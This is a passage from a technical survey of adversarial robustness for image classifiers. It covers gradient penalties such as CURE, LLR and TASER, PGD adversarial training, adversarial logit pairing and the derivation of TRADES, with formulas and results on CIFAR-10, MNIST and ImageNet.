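To check this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, some with an l1 or l2 gradient penalty and others on single-step or seven-step adversarial examples. Networks with the same clean accuracy were almost equally vulnerable, whichever method was used. But the test attack was PGD with a radius of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, where the expansion is most likely to be accurate, so the experiment provides little evidence about attacks at 8/255. The penalties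 also had a weakness, since gradients were much larger on test images than on the training images where the penalty acts.

### The penalty from random noise

Bishop showed in 1995 that training with small random noise also amounts to a penalty on the gradient, but a quadratic one. The simplest case is a linear model with squared error. If η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then

$$\mathbb E\big[(w\cdot(x+\eta)+b-y)^2\big]=(w\cdot x+b-y)^2+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert_2^2.$$

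The cross term vanishes because the noise is as often positive as negative. For a network with output $f$, the gradient $\nabla f$ replaces $w$. Another term contains the curvature of $f$, but it averages out once the network predicts the mean label for each input.

The noise penalty is proportional to the square of the noise level σ, while the penalty from an attack is proportional to its radius ε. Halving both σ and ε therefore cuts the noise penalty to a quarter but only halves the attack penalty. This is another reason why noise augmentation does so little against small adversarial changes.

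### Double backpropagation and its cost

Training with a gradient penalty starts with a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to the image, which gives the input gradient $g$. The penalty is a function of $g$, so computing how it changes with the weights requires differentiating through the backward pass as well. Drucker and Le Cun introduced this procedure in the early 1990s to improve accuracy on ordinary test data, and called it double backpropagation.

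*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compares training times for a Swin transformer, a vision transformer that compares patches within local windows. Training with the gradient penalty took five passes through the network and 1.85 seconds per batch of images. Ordinary training took two passes and 0.75 seconds, and adversarial training with three-step PGD took eight passes and 2.94 seconds. Each extra PGD step adds two passes, so ten-step training would need 22. Single-step adversarial training would need four, one fewer than the penalty.

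### Penalties on the slope

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, were early to test double backpropagation as a defence. Their objective penalises the squared l2 norm:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\lVert\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\rVert_2^2.$$

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and images of letters (notMNIST). They attacked each network mainly with FGSM examples, generated either on that network or on another and then transferred. The penalised networks withstood transferred examples well, and at large ε they generally did better than networks trained on FGSM examples. But Ross and Doshi-Velez had chosen λ by accuracy on transferred FGSM examples, and they acknowledged that their networks seemed vulnerable to attackers with full access. The accuracies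 from these tests are therefore not comparable with robust accuracies measured using PGD or AutoAttack.

The Jacobian penalty, from Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), acts on the logits instead of the loss. If $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and there are $K$ classes, the version in Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, is

$$\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\nabla_x z_k(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

The difference matters when the network is confident. With cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss is

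$$\nabla_xL=\sum_k(p_k-y_k)\nabla_xz_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. As the network becomes certain of the right answer, every $p_k-y_k$ approaches zero and the loss gradient vanishes, however steep the logits are. A penalty on the loss gradient then stops acting, but the Jacobian penalty does not. Its drawback is cost, because a direct calculation needs a backward pass for every class.

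Kozyra and Reinert used the Jacobian penalty as a baseline against image corruptions such as noise and blur. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it raised accuracy from 73.36% to 81.39%. No attacker chose those corruptions, so the 81.39% is not a robust accuracy. It also predicts little about robust accuracy, because a classifier can withstand random changes and still fail on worst-case ones.

### How a small gradient can hide a steep loss

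The first-order expansion ignores the curvature of the loss surface. If the surface bends upwards, the attacker gains more than the expansion predicts. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so doubling ε doubles the first-order term but roughly quadruples the error.

A single input shows how much this can matter. Suppose the loss must rise by 1 before the label changes, the slope at the image is $g$ and the curvature is ν. The attacker needs a distance $r$ that satisfies

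$$gr+\tfrac12\nu r^2=1.$$

With a slope of 1 and no curvature, the distance is 1. With a curvature of 4, it falls to 0.5. If a gradient penalty then reduces the slope to 0.1, the first-order calculation gives a distance of 10, but the actual distance with a curvature of 4 is 0.68. Even with a slope of zero, it is only 0.71.

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) proved bounds of this kind for many inputs, assuming that the loss is approximately quadratic near the image. They also warned that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness. A network can have a low penalty if its loss is flat at the training images but steep just beyond them. This flatness can also cause gradient masking and make robustness tests too optimistic.

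### CURE

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduces curvature, and asked whether reducing curvature directly would produce the same robustness. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and its eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions. The sum of their squares equals the average of $\lVert Hz\rVert^2$ over Gaussian random directions $z$. Sampling many directions would be expensive, and only a few eigenvalues are large, so their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), uses one direction that tends to have high curvature:

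$$L(x)+\gamma\,\lVert\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)\rVert_2^2,\qquad z=\frac{\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L(x))}{\lVert\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L(x))\rVert_2}.$$

The penalty compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a distance $h$ away in the FGSM direction. It only encourages the two gradients to match, whereas FGSM training trains the network to classify the moved image correctly.

The CURE experiments fine-tuned ordinarily trained networks for 20 epochs (passes through the training set) on CIFAR-10. Under PGD-20 at 8/255, robust accuracy was 36.3% for an 18-layer residual network and 41.4% for a larger, wider one. The adversarially trained networks in the comparison scored 43.7% and 45.8%. Using 100 PGD steps lowered the larger CURE network's accuracy only to 41.1%. Its accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. These results give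 no sign of severe gradient masking.

Input-gradient penalties also complicate the idea of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear loss is vulnerable only if its slope is steep, and removing curvature makes the slope at the image a reliable predictor of the loss throughout the ball of allowed perturbations.

### LLR

The local linearity regulariser (LLR) of Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measures the failure of the first-order expansion over the whole ball:

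$$\gamma(\epsilon,x)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla L(x)\big|.$$

The change in loss is the predicted change plus an error of at most γ, so

$$|L(x+\delta)-L(x)|\le|\delta\cdot\nabla L(x)|+\gamma(\epsilon,x).$$

A small gradient together with a small γ would therefore guarantee that no attack inside the ball raises the loss much. LLR penalises both:

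$$L(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon,x)+\mu\,|\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}\cdot\nabla L(x)|,$$

where $\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}$ is the change at which the linear prediction is worst. Training has to search for that change with gradient steps, so LLR brings back an inner search like that of adversarial training, though a shorter one. The search may miss the true maximum, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

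Qin and colleagues also measured γ during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It was around 10 when training used one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 with four or more. A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3, so a linear prediction with an error of 10 is useless.

For the main comparison they trained 28-layer wide residual networks with softplus activations. The usual activation, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and has a kink there, while softplus is a smooth version of it. The strongest attack aimed at each wrong class in turn and used differences between logits, which avoids the worst effects of logit scaling. The accuracies at 8/255 were:

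| Training method | Clean (%) | FGSM-20, weak (%) | Untargeted, strong (%) | Multi-targeted, strongest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.11 | 56.76 | 53.96 | 48.79 |
| TRADES (penalises differences between clean and adversarial outputs) | 87.40 | 51.63 | 50.46 | 49.48 |
| CURE | 84.31 | 48.56 | 47.28 | 45.43 |
| LLR | 86.83 | 54.24 | 52.99 | 51.13 |

PGD training has the highest accuracy under the two weaker attacks but falls behind LLR and TRADES under the strongest one. Its accuracy drops eight percentage points between the first attack and the last, while LLR's drops three. A 40-layer LLR network reached 52.81% under the multi-targeted attack. That attack was nearly as strong as AutoAttack against the published network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 44.54% accuracy under it and 44.04% under AutoAttack.

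A published CURE network had 37.57% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack, lower than in the original PGD-20 test. The retrained CURE network in the table scored almost eight points higher, but Qin and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in their retrained networks to the learning-rate schedule.

On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues reported that LLR reached 47% accuracy at 4/255 under the strong untargeted attack and trained five times as fast as adversarial training. They tested only the first 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10, the multi-targeted attack lowered LLR's accuracy by about another two points, so the ImageNet figure is probably somewhat high too.

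GradAlign, a related penalty on changes in the gradient's direction, belongs with the repairs to single-step training.

### Smooth activations and ImageNet

These results suggested that a penalty needs information from beyond the original image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues showed that the plain gradient penalty can do much better than its reputation if the network is smooth. Their objective is close to the first-order formula:

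$$0.8\,L(x)+1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{s}\,\lVert\nabla_xL(x)\rVert_1,\qquad \epsilon=\tfrac{4}{255},\quad s=0.225.$$

Dividing ε by $s$ converts it to the scale of the pixel values that the network receives. The penalty's weight relative to the clean loss is 1.5 times the weight that the expansion gives for a full attack.

They applied it to a Swin transformer that had already learned ImageNet, and trained for another 100 epochs without adversarial examples. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on three-step PGD examples, following a leading recipe. The accuracies under AutoAttack were:

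| Radius | Gradient penalty (%) | PGD-3 training (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 77.78 | 77.20 | −0.58 |
| 1/255 | 72.04 | 72.46 | 0.42 |
| 2/255 | 66.20 | 67.38 | 1.18 |
| 4/255 | 51.58 | 56.12 | 4.54 |

At ε = 4/255, the penalty reaches 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and takes about 63% of the measured time per batch. The accuracy gap between the two methods roughly triples from ε = 1/255 to 2/255 and almost quadruples from 2/255 to 4/255, as it would if curvature caused the error. However, the adversarial training used only ε = 4/255, and training at a smaller radius might have widened the gap at 1/255 and 2/255. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

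Two checks suggest that the defence does not rely on gradient masking, an obvious concern when a penalty makes gradients small. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks found adversarial examples for only another 0.02% of images. The penalised network's accuracy was 63.59% on examples made on the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% when PGD used the penalised network's own gradients. If those gradients were useless, the transferred examples should have reduced accuracy more than PGD did.

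The gradient penalty worked much better with smooth activation functions than with ReLU. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a 50-layer residual network with ReLU and two smooth alternatives, GeLU and SiLU, using either the gradient penalty or adversarial training. With the gradient penalty, accuracy under AutoAttack was 6.82% for ReLU, 30.00% for GeLU and 30.58% for SiLU, and clean accuracy with ReLU fell to 16.94%. The activation function made little difference to adversarial training, which reached 31.60%, 32.64% and 33.40% under AutoAttack, respectively.

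A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient jumps at the boundaries between pieces. Double backpropagation uses the derivative of the gradient, which does not capture those jumps, so training may reduce the penalty poorly or not at all. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training failed without an adaptive optimiser and a small initial learning rate. Earlier failures of gradient penalties may be partly due to such choices.

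The remaining gap at 4/255 fits the hidden-steepness explanation. The penalised and adversarially trained networks had the same average l2 gradient norm on clean images, 0.31, but the gradient and the curvature both rose faster in the penalised network along the path to an adversarial image.

The penalty also came close to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network at 8/255. The penalised network reached 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% under AutoAttack, compared with 69.81% and 42.05% for PGD-3 training. This comparison is less secure. The adversarial baseline is labelled ε = 4 in the results, so it may have trained at half the test radius. The penalised network also scored 46.66% under PGD with 50 steps and five restarts, seven points above its AutoAttack score.

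### TASER and the effect of augmentation

The penalties so far treat all directions in the space of images alike. Kozyra and Reinert proposed a penalty that depends on which images are probable. TASER (task-aware Stein regularisation) adds

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E\Big[\big(\Delta f(x)+s(x)\cdot\nabla f(x)\big)^2\Big],\qquad s(x)=\nabla_x\log p(x).$$

The score $s(x)$, which a diffusion model estimates, points in the direction that increases an image's probability fastest. The function $f$ is a smooth measure of how close the wrong classes' logits come to the true class's logit, and its Laplacian $\Delta f$ is the sum of its second derivatives over all pixel values. The penalty combines this curvature with the sensitivity of $f$ along the score. If images followed a standard Gaussian distribution, the penalty's average would equal an ordinary gradient penalty plus an ordinary curvature penalty.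 Photographs do not follow that distribution, so the score can shift the penalty towards some directions and away from others.

On its own, TASER gives little protection. An 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples reached 10.60% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, up from zero. Kozyra and Reinert therefore added TASER to adversarial training, at first without flips or crops. Across five adversarial training methods, it raised the mean of AutoAttack and SPSA accuracy by an average of 6.32 points.

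They then repeated the experiment for TRADES with different amounts of augmentation. Full augmentation means random flips and random crops of padded images.

| Augmentation | Clean, TRADES (%) | Clean, TRADES + TASER (%) | AutoAttack, TRADES (%) | AutoAttack, TRADES + TASER (%) | Change under AutoAttack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 65.9 | 22.0 | 29.4 | +7.4 |
| Flips | 72.3 | 65.4 | 28.7 | 30.0 | +1.3 |
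| Full | 74.1 | 61.9 | 34.4 | 25.7 | −8.7 |

Flips and crops alone add 12.4 points, more than TASER adds in any row. The best score in the table comes from TRADES without the penalty. Tests without augmentation alone would have shown a clear improvement that disappears under the usual training procedure.

Kozyra and Reinert suggest that the diffusion model's score does not suit augmented images, but they acknowledge that the experiment does not isolate this cause. Their explanation is plausible for crops, which add artificial borders, but less convincing for flips. A mirrored photograph of a truck is about as natural as the original, yet flips alone removed most of the gain. The penalty and augmentation may instead both limit overfitting, in which case the penalty would have less to improve when augmentation is used and might also be too strong.

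The test covers one dataset, one small network and one adversarial training method. Results also vary considerably between runs. TRADES without augmentation scored 18.9% in the first experiment and 22.0% in the second, so the gain of 1.3 points with flips may be chance. Even the augmented baseline is weak at 34.4%, well below the 42.05% that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained from PGD-3 training on a network of similar size. But the reversal from +7.4 to −8.7 is much larger than the variation between runs, so it is good evidence that gains from TASER without augmentation do not carry over to this training procedure.

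Gradient penalties do not always conflict with augmentation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained their ImageNet transformer with mixup, random erasing and other random alterations, and it still reached 51.58%. TASER also worked alongside flips and crops in a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, where Kozyra and Reinert computed the penalty on the unaugmented copy of each image. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 73.36% to 81.78%, but that experiment included no attacks.

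## Adversarial training with projected gradient descent

A gradient penalty estimates the worst loss in the ε ball from the slope at the original image, and the estimate fails when the loss surface curves. Adversarial training instead searches the ball for a high-loss image at every training step and trains on the result. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the search, and their method, PGD training, became the reference for nearly every later defence.

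### The min-max objective

PGD training aims to minimise the average worst-case loss over the $n$ training images:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{x'\in\mathcal B_\epsilon(x_i)} L(\theta,x',y_i).$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. FGSM training fits the same objective but approximates the inner maximisation crudely, with a single step. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

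A cross-entropy loss below log 2, or about 0.69, means that the network gives the true class a probability above one half and so classifies the image correctly. If the maximum loss over the ball around an image is below this value, the ball contains no adversarial example. However, PGD may miss the maximum, so in practice training with it does not guarantee this.

### One training step

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8, a step size of 2 and N = 7 attack steps, all in brightness steps out of 255. One update of the weights goes as follows:

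1. Take a batch of training images and apply the usual random crops and flips.
2. With the weights fixed, attack each image with PGD: start at a random point in the ball and take seven sign steps of size 2, clipping after each one.
3. Compute the loss on the resulting images with their true labels, and update the weights to reduce it.

Suppose a pixel's value is 100, its random start is 97 and the gradient is positive at every step. The value rises to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107, then reaches the limit of 108 and stays there. The network trains only on the altered images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had averaged the losses on clean and attacked images. The altered images are not reused after the update, because the next attack has to target the new weights.

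### Why the gradient at the adversarial example works

Step 3 treats the adversarial example as a fixed image, although it depends on the weights. The justification is Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. Let $\varphi(\theta)$ be the highest loss in the ball around one image, and suppose that a single point $x^*$ reaches it. If the loss is smooth enough, then

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x^*,y).$$

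A small change in the weights changes the loss at $x^*$ and also moves the maximum to a slightly different image. This move has no first-order effect on the maximum loss, because $x^*$ already maximises the loss within the ball.

For example, if the loss is $-wx'$ with a single input, the worst input within $\epsilon$ of $x$ is $x'=x-\epsilon\operatorname{sign}(w)$, so the highest loss is $-wx+\epsilon|w|$. Its derivative with respect to $w$ is $-x+\epsilon\operatorname{sign}(w)$. Holding $x'$ at its worst value and differentiating $-wx'$ gives the same answer.

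Real networks don't meet the conditions of Danskin's theorem. ReLU networks aren't differentiable everywhere, and PGD finds local maxima of the loss instead of the global one. Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands exactly on a non-differentiable point, and that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region, so the update still reduces the worst loss in that region.

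A more serious problem arises when several images share the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues claim that the update lowers the worst-case loss in this case too, but their proof shows only that the loss rises along the gradient, which does not imply that it falls in the opposite direction. For example, if the worst-case loss is the larger of θ and −θ, the two are tied at θ = 0, and a step against the gradient of either one raises the maximum.

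Exact ties between loss maxima are probably rare, but near-ties seem common. PGD reached maxima with similar losses from different random starts, yet these maxima were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation ball, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles. The loss dipped on the line between two maxima but stayed well above the loss at a random point. A training update that corrects the classifier on one of these images could therefore increase its loss on another.

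The better evidence for the method is that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. Robust accuracy on test images can still decline late in training (robust overfitting). One random start per image is enough because another start would probably find a different adversarial example with about the same loss, and the image gets a new start in the next epoch.

### The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments

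For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers, of 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training, its accuracy was 99.2% on clean images but only 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. After they trained it with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01, its accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 93.2% under the same PGD attack.

Part of this success on MNIST comes from thresholding the input. The trained network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs zero for any pixel value below a certain level, so small changes to dark pixels disappear. MNIST digits are almost black and white, so a threshold can separate the two even when every value can move by 0.3, but colour photographs have no such gap. Mądry and colleagues also built these features into networks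 by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled them on every test image.

For CIFAR-10 they compared a residual network with a version whose layers were ten times wider. These are the accuracies at ε = 8/255:

| Network | Training | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD-7 (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
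| Narrow | PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

The networks trained on FGSM examples are more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, but their accuracy under PGD is zero. They learned to recognise the narrow set of changes that FGSM makes. Compared with FGSM training, PGD training somewhat lowers accuracy under FGSM but raises accuracy under PGD by more than 40 points.

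Widening the PGD-trained network raised accuracy by 7.9 points on clean images but by only 2.1 points under PGD-20. Some very small MNIST networks gave every image the same label after PGD training, although they learned to classify the images with ordinary training. Separating the balls of perturbed images around each original takes a more complicated boundary than separating the originals alone, and a small network may not be able to represent it.

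### Counting the passes

Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass, and so does the weight update. With N attack steps, a batch therefore takes 2(N + 1) passes, compared with two in ordinary training.

| Attack steps N | Passes for the attack | Passes for the update | Total | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
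| 7 (CIFAR-10) | 14 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 22 | 11 |
| 40 (MNIST) | 80 | 2 | 82 | 41 |

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, put the slowdown at a factor of N for an N-step attack, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) likewise puts ten-step training at ten times the computation. Both figures leave out the weight update, but they also slightly overstate the computation in each attack step, because its backward pass can skip the gradients for the weights. Extra hardware does not remove the delay entirely, because each attack step needs the result of the one before.

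Adversarial training with projected gradient descent adds computation only during training. The trained network classifies an image in one forward pass, whereas randomised smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of it.

### Why PGD training became the reference

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences in 2018, and PGD training was one of the two that did not rely on misleading gradients. The other was cascade adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on a previously trained network. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what had been claimed. PGD training kept over 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.015, compared with about 15% for cascade training, and kept 47% at 0.031.

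Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences, had included adversarial training. It replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, a step that ordinary gradients cannot pass through. Its designers trained against an attack adapted to the encoding and reported 80% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used a better approximation of the gradient and reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy of PGD training without the encoding. The network had trained only on weak adversarial examples, because a design that makes them harder for an attacker to find can also make them harder to find during training.

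When Croce and Hein re-tested 49 classifiers with AutoAttack, 13 lost more than 10 points of accuracy. The published CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, and their MNIST network lost 1.12 points, from 89.62% to 88.50%. On MNIST, the gradient-free Square Attack lowered accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for the best gradient-based attack. This may be because the network's threshold filters have zero gradient below the threshold.

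AutoAttack changed the ranking of defences even more than their scores. Croce and Hein used it to test 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255. Seven had higher published robust accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network but scored lower under AutoAttack, and one fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Nine classifiers scored higher than the 2017 network, and almost all of these used variants of adversarial training, some with additional training images. LLR, the local linearity penalty, was an exception, though it also searches the perturbation ball during training.

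In a survey, Zhao and colleagues still call training with multi-step attacks the conventional form of adversarial training, and researchers continue to use it as a baseline.

### Larger radii and other norms

A network trained at one radius is at least as accurate at smaller radii, but its accuracy can drop at larger ones. The MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply soon after ε passed 0.3. This would be expected from its threshold filters, since a threshold can completely remove changes up to a certain size but fail abruptly beyond it.

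Robustness in one norm also implies very little about robustness in another. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier were perfectly robust in the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255. An l2 attacker could put the whole change into a single pixel value, so the guarantee would cover l2 changes only up to a length of 0.031. The usual l2 test radius of 0.5 is 16 times larger and lets one value change by half its range. The usual l1 budget of 12 lets the attacker take twelve values from zero to full brightness. PGD training in the l-infinity ball never includes such large changes to individual values.

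*Auto-ART* (2026) reports that, for ten classifiers from RobustBench, accuracy averaged over several norms was 12.3 points lower than under l-infinity attacks alone, and worst-case accuracy across norms was 23.5 points lower. The classifiers trained against l-infinity attacks were consistently weakest against l1 attacks. The size of these drops depends on the radii chosen, since there is no natural way to equate an l1 budget with an l-infinity one, but an attacker who can choose the norm clearly gains a lot.

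*A Guide to Robust Generalization* evaluated 40 pretrained networks fine-tuned on six small datasets, using ten-step l-infinity attacks at 4/255 and two versions of the training loss. It tested them on clean images, on common corruptions such as blur, and with AutoAttack at 4/255 in l-infinity, 2.0 in l2 and 75 in l1. On two of the datasets, the best network kept more than 80% accuracy in all five tests.

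Networks that did well in one test also tended to do well in the others. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.85 for large networks and 0.61 for small ones. Rank correlations do not show how much accuracy is lost from one norm to another, and this average uses absolute values, so a reversed ranking would count as agreement. Robustness can therefore carry over, but a designer has to test for it each time.

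Researchers who need robustness to attacks in several norms still train for it specifically. They measure it with union accuracy, the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under all three of l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks. Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest of the three separate scores. *S2O* (2026), for example, reports its best union accuracy from adding a regulariser to an existing multi-norm training method, not from l-infinity training alone.

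Even within one norm, testing at a single radius gives an incomplete comparison of classifiers. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured the accuracy of 30 robust classifiers over a range of radii. Changing the l-infinity radius moved each of the ten ImageNet classifiers at least two places in the ranking. They found only one pair whose l-infinity curves crossed above the standard test radius, so most of the reordering probably happens at smaller radii, where clean accuracy has more effect on the ranking.

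### The missing certificate

PGD training does not guarantee a minimum robust accuracy, and this has not changed since 2017. Scionis and colleagues can only compare attacks with the best result from a large pool of them. In the l-infinity norm, AutoAttack was between 98.3% and 99.7% as effective as the pool on 13 classifiers that they had not used to design their own combination of attacks. The standard scores are therefore close to what the best known attacks can achieve, but how far they are from the true worst case is still unknown.

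Adversarial training with PGD does not guarantee a minimum accuracy under attack. In Croce and Hein's re-test, AutoAttack reduced the PGD-trained MNIST network to 88.50% accuracy, which is only an upper limit on the true figure. The re-test also included an MNIST classifier trained so that its robustness could be verified. Its designers proved that it keeps at least 93.32% accuracy at ε = 0.3, and AutoAttack reduced it to 93.96%, so its true accuracy under attack lies within that 0.64-point range.

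## Penalties that match clean and adversarial outputs

PGD training teaches the network to label adversarial images correctly, but the loss never compares an adversarial image with its original. Two well-known penalties, adversarial logit pairing and TRADES, add this comparison by measuring how far the network's output moves when an attacker changes the image, and training keeps that distance small. Adversarial logit pairing lost most of its apparent robustness within a few months. TRADES became a standard baseline, although some settings can also make it look more robust than it is.

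### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, compared the logits of clean and adversarial images. If $z(x)$ is the list of logits for image $x$, and $\tilde x$ is its adversarial version, their loss for a batch of $m$ images is

$$J+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m D\big(z(x_i),\,z(\tilde x_i)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the cross-entropy loss on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, and $D$ is an l2 loss. They argued that adversarial training leaves out useful information. If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat, the label identifies the result as a cat, but does not indicate that it resembles this particular cat more than any other.

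The ImageNet tests of logit pairing used ε = 16/255, four times the usual radius. The attacks took at most ten steps and were targeted, meaning that the attacker tries to produce one chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. An Inception network trained with logit pairing kept 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty and 1.5% for the best earlier defence.

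### Longer attacks and more starting points

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked a network released by Kannan and colleagues. Raising the PGD steps from 20 to 100 significantly lowered its accuracy. Attacks of up to 1,000 steps reduced its accuracy to 0.6% and produced the attacker's chosen wrong label for 98.6% of images. When any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, accuracy was 0.1%.

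Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result but said their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) report in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the released network was also trained with cross-entropy loss on clean images alone, although the original paper mainly recommends a mixture of clean and adversarial images. The 0.6% measured on the released network therefore does not directly disprove the published 27.9%.

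Mosbach and colleagues filled this gap by training networks with and without the penalty. They searched for the most damaging step size and number of steps, then repeated the attack from many random starting points. These are their results for 1,000 Tiny-ImageNet images at ε = 16/255, with a randomly chosen target class:

| Images in the cross-entropy loss | Logit pairing | Clean (%) | 10 steps, 1 start (%) | 400 steps, 100 starts (%) |
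|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only (released network) | Yes | 72.0 | 31.8 | 3.6 |
| Half clean, half adversarial | No | 46.3 | 25.1 | 9.4 |
| Half clean, half adversarial | Yes | 45.2 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Adversarial only | No | 41.2 | 25.5 | 16.3 |
| Adversarial only | Yes | 37.0 | 25.4 | 16.5 |

The released network has the highest accuracy under the weak attack and the lowest under the strong one. When all the training images are adversarial, adding the logit pairing penalty raises accuracy under attack by 0.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.2 points. When half the images are clean, the penalty raises accuracy under attack by 4.1 points, and the gain is 3.2 points in a similar CIFAR-10 experiment. Logit pairing may therefore give some real protection on top of adversarial training, but far less than the 24 points in the original ImageNet comparison.

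Kannan and colleagues also proposed two variants that save computation by not running an attack during training. Clean logit pairing matches the logits of random pairs of clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a network trained with logit squeezing kept 70.6% accuracy under the standard 40-step attack, but only 5.0% when Mosbach and colleagues used larger steps and 10,000 starting points.

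### How pairing can mask gradients

The penalty depends on the network's output at two points, the original image and the image that the training attack found. Training can lower the penalty either by making the output nearly constant throughout the ε ball, which makes the network robust, or by making the attack fail. If the loss surface has small bumps near the original image, a short attack gets stuck on one of them, where the logits have hardly changed. The penalty is then small even though adversarial examples remain elsewhere in the ball.

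The loss surfaces that Engstrom and colleagues plotted fit this explanation. Around some images, the released network's loss was bumpier than an ordinary network's, and lower close to the original image. Attacks on the released network needed more steps to converge but were eventually just as successful.

Bumps also explain why restarts matter so much. Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final loss from 10,000 starting points around single MNIST images. A loss above 2.30 means the true digit has a probability below 0.1, so another digit must be more probable. For some images, only a few starting points led to a loss that high. If one start in 1,000 succeeds, a single run has a 99.9% chance of missing the adversarial example, while the chance that 10,000 runs all miss it is about 0.005%.

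A logit penalty also depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing all the logits by ten leaves the predicted labels unchanged but reduces the distance between any two lists of logits tenfold. The cross-entropy loss counteracts this shrinkage because it is lower when correct predictions are more confident, but some of the reduction in the penalty may still come from smaller logits.

### Deriving TRADES

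Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, arrived at a similar penalty by splitting the error that a defence should reduce. Suppose two classes have labels $Y=\pm1$, and the classifier's answer is the sign of a score $f(X)$. The answer is wrong when $f(X)Y\le0$. Natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Robust error is the share of clean images whose ε ball contains at least one image that the classifier gets wrong.

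An image can count towards the robust error for one of two reasons. Either the classifier already mislabels the clean image, or it labels the clean image correctly but a boundary between the classes passes within ε. The share of images in the latter group is the boundary error, and no image belongs to both groups, so

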